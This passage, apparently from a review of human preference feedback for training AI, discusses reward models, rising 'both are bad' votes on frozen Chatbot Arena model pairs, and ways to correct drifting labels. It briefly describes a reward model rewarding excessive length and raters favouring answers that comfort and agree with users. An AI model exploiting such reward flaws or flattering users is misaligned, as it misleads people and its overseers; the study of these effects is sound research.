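Changing only the wording of the question is cheaper, but it gave significant effects only for some accounts in some settings.

The tests appear to count choices, not people, so the evidence from ten people per group is weaker than the p-values below 0.01 suggest. Still, the first experiment involved far more people and used random assignment. People who want the same outcome can evidently compare the same kind of paths in different ways, depending on what the screen shows them. So perhaps no single account describes how people compare paths, and instructions that ask for a comparison with the best possible behaviour might make feedback less dependent on the current policy. The study didn't test this, because nobody in it watched a learner improve.

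### New language models give new answers to judge

Companies train language models on comparisons too. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual procedure, in which people compare answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A penalty keeps the language model from moving too far from the original model.

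In the common setup for language models, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action. Nothing follows the answer, so partial return and regret predict the same choices, and Cho and colleagues' extra term has nothing to measure. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues point out that the predictions differ again when a model is judged over a longer series of decisions, such as a conversation.

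The distinction from the first section between what the trainer sees and how she judges it remains. What she sees certainly changes. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, measured this on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people write a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for one answer, a tie or both being bad. Between May 2023 and August 2024, the models improved so much that an average one from the end of the period would be expected to score about 78 per cent against an average one from the start. In the last month, 80 per cent of the models that voters saw had a higher rating than any model on the site in May 2023.

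A reward model fitted to the earlier votes would have had few examples of the later kind of answer. Suppose people compare answers of one or two paragraphs and usually prefer the longer one. The reward model may learn that length is good and give its highest score to a ten-page answer that nobody wants. This can happen because the comparisons included no ten-page answers, even though the old choices were correct and the judges haven't changed. The penalty limits this problem by keeping the new answers close to the old ones. Another remedy is to collect labels on whatever the current policy produces, as DAgger does.

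### Do raters judge the same answer differently later?

Direct evidence on this second effect is limited. The best comes from a preprint by Chen and colleagues, which examines 1,260,967 Arena votes on pairs of models that did not change during the period. Some models were dated versions that companies promise not to alter, and others had published weights. Voters learned the models' names only after voting.

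On average, the share of "both are bad" votes for a given pair rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from a base of about 17 per cent over the whole period. For the fourteen pairs with many votes in both 2023 and 2024, it went from 15.5 to 23.3 per cent, and it rose in every pair. The rise appears in several narrower comparisons:

| Votes on the same pair of models | Rise in "both are bad", points a month |
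|---|---|
| All votes | 1.71 |
| Easy English prompts, no follow-up questions | 1.30 |
| Same voter, followed for at least a month | 1.90 |
| Same voter on the same pair, at least a month apart | 2.30 |
| Each voter's first recorded vote, by month of arrival | 1.25 |

The rise within individual voters counts against the idea that enthusiasts simply left and sceptics replaced them. The last row suggests that newcomers arrived with higher standards, although they may also have been different kinds of people.

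Relative judgements changed much less. When voters picked a winner in 2024, the stronger model's share of the wins showed no trend over the seven months, with a 95 per cent interval for the change of about 2 points either way. That share had fallen in 2023, when there were fewer votes. Selection is also a problem, because the pairs on which voters still pick a winner may become less typical as they reject more pairs outright. Even so, we would expect this pattern if each voter's standard had risen by the same amount for both answers.

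The study kept the models the same, but they answered new prompts each time, so the answers varied too. The log contains no text. If people gradually asked harder questions, they would reject more answers without having raised their standards. Controlling for language, difficulty and the form of the conversation lowered the trend only from 1.71 to 1.57 points. The controls may miss some of what makes a question hard, but what they miss would need a large effect to explain the whole rise.

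The study also doesn't show that better models caused the change. Chen and colleagues didn't know which other AI systems each person had used, and the average quality of the models on the site rose almost linearly over time, so anything else that grew steadily over those months would fit the data equally well. Voters may also have become better at spotting mistakes, which would produce more rejections even if their standards hadn't risen.

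One part of the study does test exposure, because the site chose which models each voter saw. Seeing a stronger model in one vote did not make people harsher in the next. The estimate was −0.11 points for each 100 points of the earlier model's rating, and the margin of error allows only a tiny effect in the harsher direction. By contrast, the medical examiners marked borderline candidates more generously after seeing poor ones. Perhaps a single answer to an unrelated question is too little to shift expectations, while months of using better models are enough.

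The frozen models' policies never changed, so this drift isn't policy-dependent feedback in the strict sense. If voters were responding to progress, it was progress across the whole field. Labelling each answer with the model that wrote it, as PPL does for robots, wouldn't correct the drift. The label would be the same in 2023 and 2024, so an algorithm would also need the date.

Other studies come closer to holding the answer fixed, but they don't vary what people have seen from other models. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same stored pairs of responses twice, three days apart, with their first choices hidden. Their slight preferences were so inconsistent that the researchers tested their models only on strong preferences. Some reversals are therefore noise, so a study of changing standards needs a control group that judges the same pairs twice with no intervention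 in between. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents* (2020), showing people numerical or written anchors significantly changed how they rated a chatbot's answers. Context can therefore change ratings, though seeing an anchor differs from having experience with a better chatbot.

*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) hypothesises that raters under prolonged psychological strain come to prefer answers that comfort and agree with the user. This would be worse for comparisons because the shift favours one answer over the other, so it wouldn't cancel. The paper says that confirming the hypothesis would take direct evidence from raters or a controlled experiment.

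Chen and colleagues propose the experiment that would settle most of this. People would spend time with stronger or weaker AI and then judge the same saved pairs of answers. For each pair, they would choose the better answer and separately say whether each answer was acceptable. A follow-up would show how long any effect lasted.

### What this means for old ratings

When only the model's answers have changed, old comparisons are still valid for the answers they describe. They become less useful as the model stops producing such answers, but keeping them does no harm as long as the reward model also gets enough new comparisons. The main danger is trusting the reward model's scores for kinds of answers that nobody has compared.

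When raters' standards have changed, it matters whether they judged each answer separately or compared answers. Suppose raters rejected 15.5 per cent of an old model's answers in 2023, and would have rejected 12 per cent of a better model's answers by the same standard. If raters first see the better model in 2024, and rejections have risen by the 7.8 points that Chen and colleagues found in their fourteen pairs, they will reject about 20 per cent of its answers. A developer who pools the labels from both years will think the new model is worse. But raters who compare the two models' answers side by side in either year should usually favour the better one.

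A developer can't tell from comparisons alone whether either answer is good enough to use. To keep labels of whether an answer is good enough comparable, Chen and colleagues suggest having people continue to judge some frozen models. In the example, rejections of the frozen models would also rise by 7.8 points, and subtracting this from the new model's 20 per cent recovers the original 12. In a test on models whose votes hadn't contributed to the correction, the average upward trend fell from 1.40 points a month to 0.19, though three of the eighteen models still showed a significant rise. The correction works less well if standards rise faster for some kinds of answer than for others.

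Removing the drift in the labels is not always right, because people may now need more from a language model than they did in 2023. If so, the newer labels better reflect what users need, and adjusting them to the old standard would train the model to meet outdated needs.
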